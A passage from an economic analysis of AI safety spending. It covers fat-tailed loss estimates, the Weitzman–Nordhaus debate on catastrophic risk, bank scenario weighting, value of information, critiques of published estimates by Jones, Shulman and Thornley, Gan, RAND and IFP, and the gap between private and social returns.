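| 1 | No finite average | No finite average | $7.2bn | +5% |

With the limit, the return barely depends on *a*. However, all of these averages are well below the analyst's $10 billion. A Pareto distribution has that average only if *a* is about 0.3, which means two in three company-threatening incidents would destroy the company. She may have good reasons to think so, for example if regulators would probably ban the company's only product, but otherwise $10 billion looks too high.

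If losses have no limit, past incidents are a poor guide to the average loss. At *a* = 1.1, the worst 1 per cent of incidents account for about 66 per cent of the expected loss, and a record of 50 incidents has a 61 per cent chance of including none of them. The average of such a record would usually be far too low. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the general point that, with heavy tails, averages settle so slowly that the past can be very different from the future.

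*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which discusses pandemics, goes further and argues that traditional cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are unreliable. That claim seems too strong for the company, whose losses have a known upper limit, but the harm to everyone else has no such limit.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) studied what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody can put a limit on the damage. He estimated about a 5 per cent chance that the planet would eventually warm by more than 10°C and about a 1 per cent chance that it would warm by more than 20°C, though he admitted that these estimates were extremely crude.

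Weitzman's argument starts from the premise that extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a common economic model, the value of a little extra consumption is *C*^−*η*, where *C* is consumption as a fraction of today's level and *η* measures risk aversion. At *η* = 2, which he considers plausible, a little extra consumption is worth four times as much to people who have half of today's level, and 10,000 times as much to people who have 1 per cent of it. The average of this value over all possible futures, discounted for time, is how much consumption people should give up now for one guaranteed extra unit later.

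Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists knew the curve's width, the average value of extra consumption would be finite, because as disasters got larger, their probability would fall faster than the value of extra consumption rose. In practice, economists have to estimate the width from limited data, and it might be larger than they think. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has heavier tails. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of extra consumption rises exponentially, so the average is infinite however much data they collect.

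To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes a minimum level of consumption, *D*, that corresponds to death. He derives it from *λ*, which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction:

*D* = [1 + (*η* − 1)*λ*]^(−1 ÷ (*η* − 1)).

At *η* = 2 and *λ* = 100, a rough figure for the value of an individual life relative to yearly consumption, *D* is about 1 per cent of today's consumption, and extra consumption is worth at most about 10,000 times what it is worth today. Raising *λ* to 1,000 lowers *D* to about 0.1 per cent and raises that maximum to about 1 million times. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the average value grows without limit as *λ* does. The result of the cost-benefit analysis may therefore depend mostly on *λ*, which nobody can measure for a whole civilisation.

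Cutting off the worst outcomes would also give a finite answer, but that answer would depend on where the analyst made the cut. According to Weitzman, the only legitimate basis for a finite answer is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. The $12 billion company has such knowledge about its own losses, so the theorem does not undermine the estimate of its private return.

### Nordhaus's reply

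Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agrees that extreme events can matter a great deal but argues that the dismal theorem applies only under very strong assumptions. He gives the example of planners who decide how far from a fault line people may build. They might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and settle on 100 metres. Then they include rarer earthquakes, with chances of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the safe distance eventually stops growing, the tail may matter but there is still a best policy. There is no best policy if the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond. Nordhaus calls this second case strong tail dominance, and only this case is as serious as the one the dismal theorem describes.

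He objects to the assumption that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. That assumption would mean that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. But people clearly accept some tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus also doubts the temperature estimates. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies, which is correct only if they all used the same data. In Nordhaus's example, a sample of 10 observations gives an upper limit of about 0.7 for an average, and a sample of 10,000 gives about 0.02. Averaging the two limits gives 0.36, but combining the samples gives 0.02, because the large sample contains nearly all the information. Nordhaus also uses ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about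 12°C. Such a limit makes the answer finite but doesn't fully address Weitzman's point that it could still be huge and depend on the limit chosen.

Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how heavy the tail of economic disasters is. He estimates a Pareto exponent of 4.22 for falls of at least 15 per cent and 2.36 for falls of more than 70 per cent. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists usually observe.

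That calculation seems too generous. His condition uses the exponent of the probability density of consumption near zero, which is one less than the Pareto exponent he measured. The required risk aversion should therefore equal the Pareto exponent, which is 3 in his example and 2.36 for the worst disasters. The lower figure is not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses. The data also come from countries that survived wars and depressions, so they are weak evidence about events that could end a civilisation.

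Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they would be. Likewise, a loss to the AI company counts towards the programme's return only if the programme can reduce it. If the programme were useless in half of company-threatening incidents and removed 20 per cent of the loss in the rest, its return would fall to −6 per cent.

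In a follow-up article, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the mathematics. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", but he still recommended watching for one, and his list of possible extreme events included "robotic enslavement". Given their disagreement, an AI company or a government could test its estimate by adding more and more extreme incidents to the table and checking whether the return approaches a stable value.

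### How banks report weighted losses

IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, requires banks to set money aside for loans that might go bad. Banks base the amount on a probability-weighted average of losses across several possible economic futures, which they publish every year. Using only the most likely forecast would usually give too low a figure, because a recession increases loan losses by more than a boom reduces them.

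Standard Chartered's *Annual Report 2025 risk review and capital review* gives the weights of three scenarios and the provisions the bank would need under each one alone. The figures cover loans that have not yet become credit-impaired, before most of the management's own adjustments:

| Scenario | Weight | Provisions under this scenario alone |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | 59% | $878m |
| Market correction, a modest downturn | 26% | $979m |
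| Bank capital stress test, a severe global downturn | 15% | $1,376m |

The weighted average is $979 million, and a $12 million adjustment brings the reported figure to $991 million. Readers who think the bank is too optimistic can apply their own weights. For example, moving one percentage point of weight from the base forecast to the stress test would add about $5 million, or half a per cent.

The AI company could publish a similar table:

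| Scenario | Weight | Return if this scenario has a 100% weight | Contribution to the expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 80% | −100% | −80 points |
| Contained incident | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Major incident | 4.5% | +1,100% | +49.5 points |
| Company-threatening incident | 0.5% | +9,900% | +49.5 points |

None of the four returns is close to 19 per cent. The bank's provisions would be 57 per cent higher in its worst scenario than in the base forecast, so an error in the weights has a limited effect. But moving one percentage point of weight from "no serious incident" to the company-threatening scenario would raise the AI company's return by 100 percentage points.

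The bank also runs a Monte Carlo simulation of 50 economic scenarios, based on how much economies have varied since 1990. The simulation added only $23 million to the provisions under the base forecast. The bank added another $90 million because it considered trade and geopolitical uncertainty unusually high, and most of that came from using the three weighted scenarios instead of the simulation. Fifty simulated scenarios can also be too few to capture rare events, since they would include no instance of a scenario with a 0.5 per cent chance 78 per cent of the time.

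Standard Chartered also tested economic variables one at a time and found that none had a large effect on its own. It concluded that readers should consider whole scenarios, because in a real downturn growth, unemployment and property prices change together. This is a good argument against relying on a tornado chart, which varies one input at a time.

The weights are still judgements, and they change. Deloitte's *All clear to hold on tight the rollercoaster just set off again* reports that lenders had shifted their weights towards base and downside scenarios by the end of 2025. But banks can check their models against what borrowers do, while the AI company has no comparable way to check a 0.5 per cent weight. Standard Chartered checks its models every quarter, and at the end of 2025 it was correcting 4 of its 110 models for poor performance.

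### What better information is worth

The company could pay for research into the weight before deciding whether to fund the programme. Suppose the weight is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 per cent. The programme would lose $4.2 million on average at 0.1 per cent and gain $11.8 million at 0.9 per cent. The average of these is a gain of $3.8 million, so without further information, the company should fund the programme if it goes by expected value.

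If the company could learn the true weight first, it would fund the programme only if the weight were 0.9 per cent. It would then gain $11.8 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $5.9 million. This is $2.1 million more than the $3.8 million it expects to gain without the information, so it should pay at most $2.1 million to learn the weight.

Information is worth something only if it could change the decision. If the weight were equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 per cent, learning the true weight would be worth nothing, because the programme pays for itself either way. The same calculation can also help in deciding what to study. If the weight were known to be 0.5 per cent but effectiveness in the company-threatening scenario were equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, learning the true effectiveness would be worth $0.6 million.

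Real research could point to the wrong weight. If a study had an 80 per cent chance of identifying the right weight, whichever it was, it would be worth only $0.5 million. If it were right less than about 74 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the company should still fund the programme after a discouraging result. Delay would also make the information less valuable. If perfect information took a year to arrive, and the delay reduced both the programme's cost and its benefits by a fifth, the information would be worth about $0.9 million instead of $2.1 million.

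## What do published estimates for AI safety spending find?

The 19 per cent return is for an invented company that counts only its own losses. Most published estimates for AI are of how much a whole country should spend, and they count everyone's lives, so they don't describe any company's return. The best known, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), finds that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in most of the cases it considers. The argument behind that figure is a good reason to spend more than anyone does now, but the figure appears to depend on a mistake about time. The other estimates are less informative about how much to spend, and the claim that most resembles a return isn't supported by any calculation of benefits.

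### The value of avoiding a 1 per cent risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

At that rate, a person would pay 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of dying. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger might arrive within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that investing 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending works.

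The $100,000 is probably too high for many people, because the evidence behind the $10 million comes from much smaller risks and people can't pay more than they have. Halving the figure would still leave a very large sum, so this weakness matters less than uncertainty about the risk.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. The pandemic was fairly short, whereas spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for a decade adds up to 10 per cent of a year's output.

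### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides her income *y* between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk of extinction, *x*. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of several years. She chooses *x* to get the highest value of

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit she gets from consumption during the period, *δ*(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value to her of the rest of her life if she survives, and *β* discounts *V* for the delay. The calculation leaves out the lives of future generations.

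She should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done through consumption:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*.

If *s* is the fraction of income she spends on safety, this condition becomes

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

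That is only a rough version, because both the elasticity and the risk depend on how much people spend. For the full version, Jones assumes that

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀ + *φ* × *δ*₀ × exp(−*αx*).

Jones assumes that the risk of extinction without any spending, *δ*₀, is 1 per cent, and that the danger arrives after ten years. Even unlimited spending could remove only a fraction *φ* of the risk, which Jones sets at one half. He sets *α*, the speed at which spending works, by assuming that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Risk falls with spending along the same kind of curve as in Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, except that some of the risk always remains.

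Jones chose these values because nobody has measured them, and then varied them one at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
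| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the risk (0 to 2 per cent), the share of it that could be removed (none to all) and the value of life ($5 million to $15 million). The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly when the risk was low and spending would have done little to reduce it. Raising the maximum risk to 10 per cent increased the average to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

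One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school.

### A problem with the result

Under Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP on AI safety would cost $85,000 a person and lower each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, so a country that accepted these numbers should not spend the money.

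The recommended budget also costs more than it returns. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and would remove two-thirds of the removable risk, or 0.33 percentage points. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives, because people will be older and the benefit is delayed. The reduction is therefore worth about 0.4 years of GDP, roughly a quarter of its cost.

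The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption to compare the cost with the value of life. Solving Jones's equation with these units gives exactly the published 15.8 per cent, so the mismatch seems to be in the calculation and not just in the description.

If the model included all ten years of lost consumption, the first dollar of spending in the baseline would bring 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Of the twelve cases Jones reports, only the one that includes a future generation would still justify any spending, at about 4.9 per cent of GDP instead of 29.5 per cent. In the main simulations, spending would be worthwhile in roughly 15 per cent of runs instead of 67 per cent.

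With the correction, the baseline risk would have to exceed 2.4 per cent for any spending to be worthwhile. Some experts would accept a risk that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, though those questions were not about the next ten years. By contrast, the median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's latest expert survey was only 1 per cent by 2030, even with rapid progress.

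The correction doesn't change the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk, but it shows that the recommended budget depends on the curve, which may greatly underestimate what the first dollars achieve. Jones sets the curve by asking what spending a full year's GDP would achieve, though no country has ever spent that much on anything comparable. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), an Effective Altruism Forum post, puts global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much every year for a decade would remove about 0.002 per cent of the removable risk. If the cheapest and most useful safety work comes first, as it usually does in other fields, the true figure should be much higher.

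A smaller budget has to reduce the risk by much less to justify its cost. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending must lower the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points to break even, which is a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk. Spending a hundredth as much, about $3.1 billion a year, would break even if it cut that risk by one part in 1,200. Jones's argument about the value of life therefore supports spending billions much more strongly than spending hundreds of billions.

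### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also rely on the interests of people alive today. They are responding to longtermists, many of whom argue that a catastrophe would be terrible mainly because it could prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives.

Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using that argument in politics. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument could also require extreme sacrifices today for a minuscule reduction in risk. A democratic government could not adopt such a policy, but it could use standard cost-benefit analysis, as it already does for other decisions.

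They estimate the risk from all global catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, and concentrate on three causes. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's probabilities for the next century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 17 per cent.

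If the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people is constant and adds up to 17 per cent over a century, it is about 1.85 per cent a decade. Five billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1.03 per cent. Allowing for people who will die of other causes first lowers this to about 1 per cent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

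That is the same risk that Jones assumes, but Shulman and Thornley's figure covers three dangers. The risk from AI alone would be a little under 0.6 per cent, and they acknowledge that this estimate is the most speculative of the three. Ord reaches his 10 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential but might leave most people alive, for example if humanity permanently lost control. Treating all of that 10 per cent as a chance of 5 billion deaths could therefore overstate the danger to people today.

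Assuming a constant risk also favors spending now. If the most dangerous period for AI is more than ten years away, the risk this decade is lower than this assumption implies. The paper acknowledges this but argues that people will probably be better prepared later, which partly offsets the effect.

Their conclusion doesn't need precise estimates, because it often holds as long as the risk exceeds some low value. At $10 million a life, a government that spent $1,000 per citizen over the decade would break even by lowering each citizen's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, a hundredth of the total risk. Some spending is justified even on a sceptic's estimate. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, removing the risk completely would be worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in total.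 A programme that removed only 1 per cent of the risk would justify spending of no more than $340 million.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The two policies differ on projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilisation recover after a disaster. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these only as far as today's citizens are willing to pay for them.

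### Is it the best use of the money?

A project can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor choice, because the same money might do more good elsewhere. A comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* raises this objection to Jones. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times cheaper than the $10 million per life that justifies Jones's spending, and the benefits are much more certain.

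The objection that charities save more lives per dollar is strong against the largest budgets. Removing a 1 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die would save 80 million lives on average. Charities that save a life for every $5,000 could save as many for $400 billion. Spending 1 per cent of US GDP for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion, so it would save fewer lives per dollar than the charities even if it eliminated the risk. A $1 billion programme would save as many lives per dollar as the charities if it removed one four-hundredth of the risk.

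One reply, which the comment begins to make, is that good charities can't expand without limit. At $5,000 a life, spending $310 billion a year would save 62 million people a year, roughly as many as die worldwide from all causes. The cost of saving a life would rise long before spending reached that level. The comment also mentions future generations, whose lives would count heavily in favour of preventing extinction.

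A government might also reply that the money was never going to those charities. US agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars per American life saved, and Jones's model compares safety spending only with private consumption. This explains why the $10 million is a fair standard for a federal programme, but it only partly answers the objection, because the government still has to compare AI safety with its other ways of protecting people. Shulman and Thornley help with that comparison by including pandemics and nuclear war, since better protective equipment or laboratory safety might reduce the risk of death more cheaply than work on AI.

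### Paying with computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reuses the model of a frontier laboratory described earlier to work out where the computing power (compute) for extra safety research should come from. The laboratory starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. At full speed, it reaches the scenario's most advanced model after 18 months. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The regulator can take compute for safety research from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer.

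In this model, some of the danger builds up with every month that a powerful AI is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each increase, but it also adds months of exposure. Whether it is better to take compute for safety from capability research or from customers depends on what happens once the most advanced AI is finished. If customers can then use most of the compute that capability research no longer needs, delay makes them wait for a large gain, and it is better to take the compute from them now. In the baseline, this is true if customers would get more than 63.5 per cent of all compute afterwards.

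Gan concludes that the laboratory should do much of the extra safety research early, which he calls front-loading. One reason is that safety knowledge lowers all later danger, so knowledge gained early protects against more of it. The other is that compute becomes more valuable to customers as models improve.

In the main example, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. The best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

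Gan describes these as results for a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk. The 75 per cent starting risk is again the AI Futures Project's figure, and the 25 per cent tests a lower one. Both results depend on how effective safety research is, which has not been measured. Cumulative hazard falls by about half in both cases, from 1.386 to about 0.71 in the first and from 0.288 to about 0.15 in the second. If the same compute cut the hazard by only a tenth, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 71 per cent, or from 25 to 23.

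As a share of the expected loss, effectiveness is 32 per cent in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. It is lower when the danger is greater because a laboratory that avoids one catastrophe is then more likely to run into another.

The model puts no money value on a catastrophe, so it gives no expected return, but a break-even loss can be calculated. If the laboratory's services were worth $60 billion a year, customers would give up about $10.5 billion. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by 11 percentage points would be worth that sacrifice if a catastrophe cost more than $95 billion. With a starting risk of 1 per cent and the same halving of the hazard, a catastrophe would have to cost more than $2.1 trillion. Permanent loss of control over AI could easily cost more than that, but the second case depends much more on whether the safety research works.

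### What must be true for spending to pay?

In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND ask what would have to be true for a measure's benefits to justify its cost, rather than choosing a probability and calculating a return. RAND's research page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* describes this approach as a cost-benefit logic for preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks.

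*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) bases plausible scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. Its subtitle gives the range of incidents considered, from industrial accidents through "9/11s" to extinction.

To see how the approach works, suppose a country of 340 million people spends $1 billion a year on preparedness. The programme could break even by preventing any one of these:

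| Loss from one incident | Incidents the programme must prevent |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 a year |
| $1 billion | 1 a year |
| $100 billion | 1 a century |
| Everyone in the country, at $10 million a life | 1 every 3.4 million years |

The first two rows are the easiest to judge. Officials could count incidents and ask whether the programme could plausibly stop 100 of them. For the $100 billion incident, they would have to decide whether the programme could lower the annual probability by 1 percentage point, which is harder, but experts could still discuss it.

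The standard in the last row is so low that almost any programme would meet it. Nobody can tell whether a programme lowers the annual chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million or not at all. Ten competing programmes could all claim to meet the standard, and the test would give no reason to prefer one of them. Asking what must be true is therefore most useful when there is some evidence about whether it is true.

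This is a reason to look closely at moderately damaging incidents. Jackson argues that they may become common as companies put AI agents into already complicated systems. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, even with safety devices. The total damage could be large even if no single incident is a catastrophe. A company or country that handles such incidents well could keep more of AI's benefits, and might eventually overtake a rival that adopted AI first but lost more to accidents.

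If Jackson is right, the benefits of preparedness in more likely scenarios alone may cover its cost, which would make its return much easier to check. But he argues from hypothetical futures and doesn't estimate how often incidents will occur or how much preparedness would save.

### An "exceptional return" without a calculation

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it on AI readiness. IFP calls this spending "an exceptional return on investment for US national security".

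The center now has about $15 million. IFP estimates that with $26 million, it could run basic tests, set baseline standards and give officials a clearer view of the main risks. With $84 million, it could test models more often, work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI and coordinate with industry. IFP based these budgets on conversations with people at AI evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. If the United States gave the center the same share of its government budget that Britain gives that institute, the center would get $850 million.

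But IFP does not calculate a return. It does not give the probability of an incident, the loss an incident would cause or how much of that loss the center would prevent. It notes that $84 million would buy one F-35A fighter jet. The comparison shows that the amount is small by the standards of defence spending, but not what the center would achieve.

IFP has evidence that better preparation is needed. When Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at carrying out cyberattacks, the White House hastily set up a task force, and officials called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that protects critical infrastructure still lacked access to Anthropic's model. These events suggest that the government was badly prepared, but they don't show how much money better preparation would have saved.

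The claim could still be right, because the center would not have to achieve much to cover its cost. Raising its budget from $15 million to $84 million costs $69 million a year. At $10 million a life, the increase would break even if it saved about seven lives a year on average. It would also break even if it lowered the annual chance of an outage like the CrowdStrike failure, which cost the largest US companies an estimated $5.4 billion, by 1.3 percentage points.

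Good tests alone are not enough to meet that standard. The center mostly produces information, which prevents losses only if it leads a company or an agency to act differently. If developers released the same models with the same safeguards whatever the center found, its tests would prevent almost nothing. Congress should also ask what it would gain by spending another $58 million a year to raise the budget from $26 million to $84 million, since the smaller budget may already pay for the most valuable tests.

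The estimates differ in what they assume and in how far they go towards a return. The break-even figure for Shulman and Thornley uses Jones's $10 million value of life:

| Estimate | Payer | Risk assumed | Effectiveness assumed or needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | United States | 1% chance of extinction, after ten years | A year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75% | 15.8% of GDP a year as published, but zero if all ten years of cost count |
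| Shulman and Thornley | US government | About 1% chance of death per citizen in a decade, from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | $1,000 per citizen must lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points | Many measures pass a cost-benefit test without counting future generations |
| Gan | A laboratory's customers | 75% or 25% chance of catastrophe | Safety research cuts cumulative hazard by about half | Chance falls to 51% or 14%, with no money value |
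| Jackson and Frelinger | Whoever funds the measure | Incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more | Whatever makes benefits equal costs | Conditions for breaking even |
| IFP | US government | None given | None given | $84 million a year, with no return calculated |

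## Why does a company's return differ from society's?

Jones's estimate for the United States counts harm to everyone who might die, while the analyst at the $12 billion company counted only the company's own losses. The difference is small when the company fully compensates an incident's victims, but it can be very large for the worst incidents. Suppose an incident that threatened the company's survival did $100 billion of harm, and the company bore $10 billion of it. Its clients, their customers and people who had never dealt with the company would bear the other $90 billion.

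| | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the company-threatening scenario | $10bn | $100bn |
| Expected avoided loss in that scenario | $10m | $100m |
| Expected avoided loss in the other scenarios | $13.8m | $13.8m |
| Programme cost | $20m | $20m |
| Expected return | +19% | +469% |
| Break-even probability | 0.31% | 0.03% |

The social return would be higher still if smaller incidents also harmed people whom the company did not compensate.

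The company and the public can therefore disagree about whether the programme is worthwhile even if they agree about the danger. If the scenario that threatens the company had a weight of 0.1 per cent, the programme's return would be −21 per cent for the company and +69 per cent for society.

The company and society would also want different budgets. With the diminishing returns assumed earlier, the company's best budget was about $20 million. The same kind of curve, fitted to everyone's losses, gives a best budget of about $155 million. Spending that much would avoid about $450 million of expected harm in total but only $77 million of the company's own losses, so the company would be $78 million worse off if it paid for the programme itself.

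### A company can lose only what it owns

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but people the company has harmed can't normally claim the shareholders' other property. Once claims against the company exceed its assets, the shareholders lose no more money if the harm is greater.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay in full for the harm they cause "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has the same reason to avoid the accident as if it would cause only $30,000 of harm. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on making it safe.

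In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *L* is the harm it would do. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

A company with assets *y*, which are less than *L*, instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*, assuming that it cares only about expected costs and must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. It stops spending when another dollar of care would save it one dollar. If it bears only a tenth of the harm, that dollar would have prevented $10 of harm in total.

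Limited liability also makes mitigation less attractive to a company than prevention. The analyst's 20 per cent effectiveness for the worst scenario might combine a 10 per cent cut in its probability with a cut in the damage from $100 billion to about $89 billion. If the company would lose $10 billion either way, the cut in damage is worth nothing to its shareholders. The private return would fall to −6 per cent, while the social return would still be 469 per cent.

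The gap is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell finds that this gives a stronger incentive, because a careful company owes nothing. With the $20 million programme, the AI company still has an expected loss of $59.2 million. If all of that were legal liability, the company would spend up to $79 million on a programme that met the required standard. However, liability was only $160 million of the $600 million loss in the major incident, and taking due care would not bring back customers who had left. A court would also have to decide what due care means for a new kind of AI system.

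Shavell treats care as effort rather than money, and MacMinn (2002) examines this assumption in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. Money that a company spends on care is no longer available to its victims, so a company that goes bankrupt anyway has in effect spent their money. This hardly matters here, because with a 0.5 per cent chance of ruin it lowers the real cost of the $20 million programme to shareholders by at most $100,000.

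### Who pays for safety in a supply chain?

A company may also spend too little on preventing incidents whose costs it could easily afford, if its customers bear the losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version of Tsoy's analysis, the agencies bear all the resulting penalties and damage to reputation.

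The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates an access fee, decides how much extra training to pay for, and chooses how much to sell. Its cost per sale is

*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the agency's own. The cost would be *a* with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how much the remaining accidents cost. Training reduces accidents faster when *β* is higher. The provider's general training is less useful than the agency's own, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well it carries over. Gordon and Loeb used a curve of the same form for security spending.

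An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency, but the industry gains much less because the rivals lose them. Tsoy finds that competing businesses therefore tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With four agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and *β* = 1, each agency's chatbot gets 41 per cent more safety training than would maximise industry profit, provided the agencies do some of the training themselves.

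In the same example, the chatbots still get about 6 per cent less training than would maximise the combined gains of businesses and consumers, so they are not too safe by that measure. The calculation also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Fiercer competition can also reduce total safety investment, because businesses with lower profits have less reason to invest in their product.

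The provider may invest too little in training because its training helps every agency, but its fees recover only part of the benefit. With subscription fees, equal bargaining power, *ρ* = 0.5 and agencies that still do some of their own training, the provider does about a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates separately.

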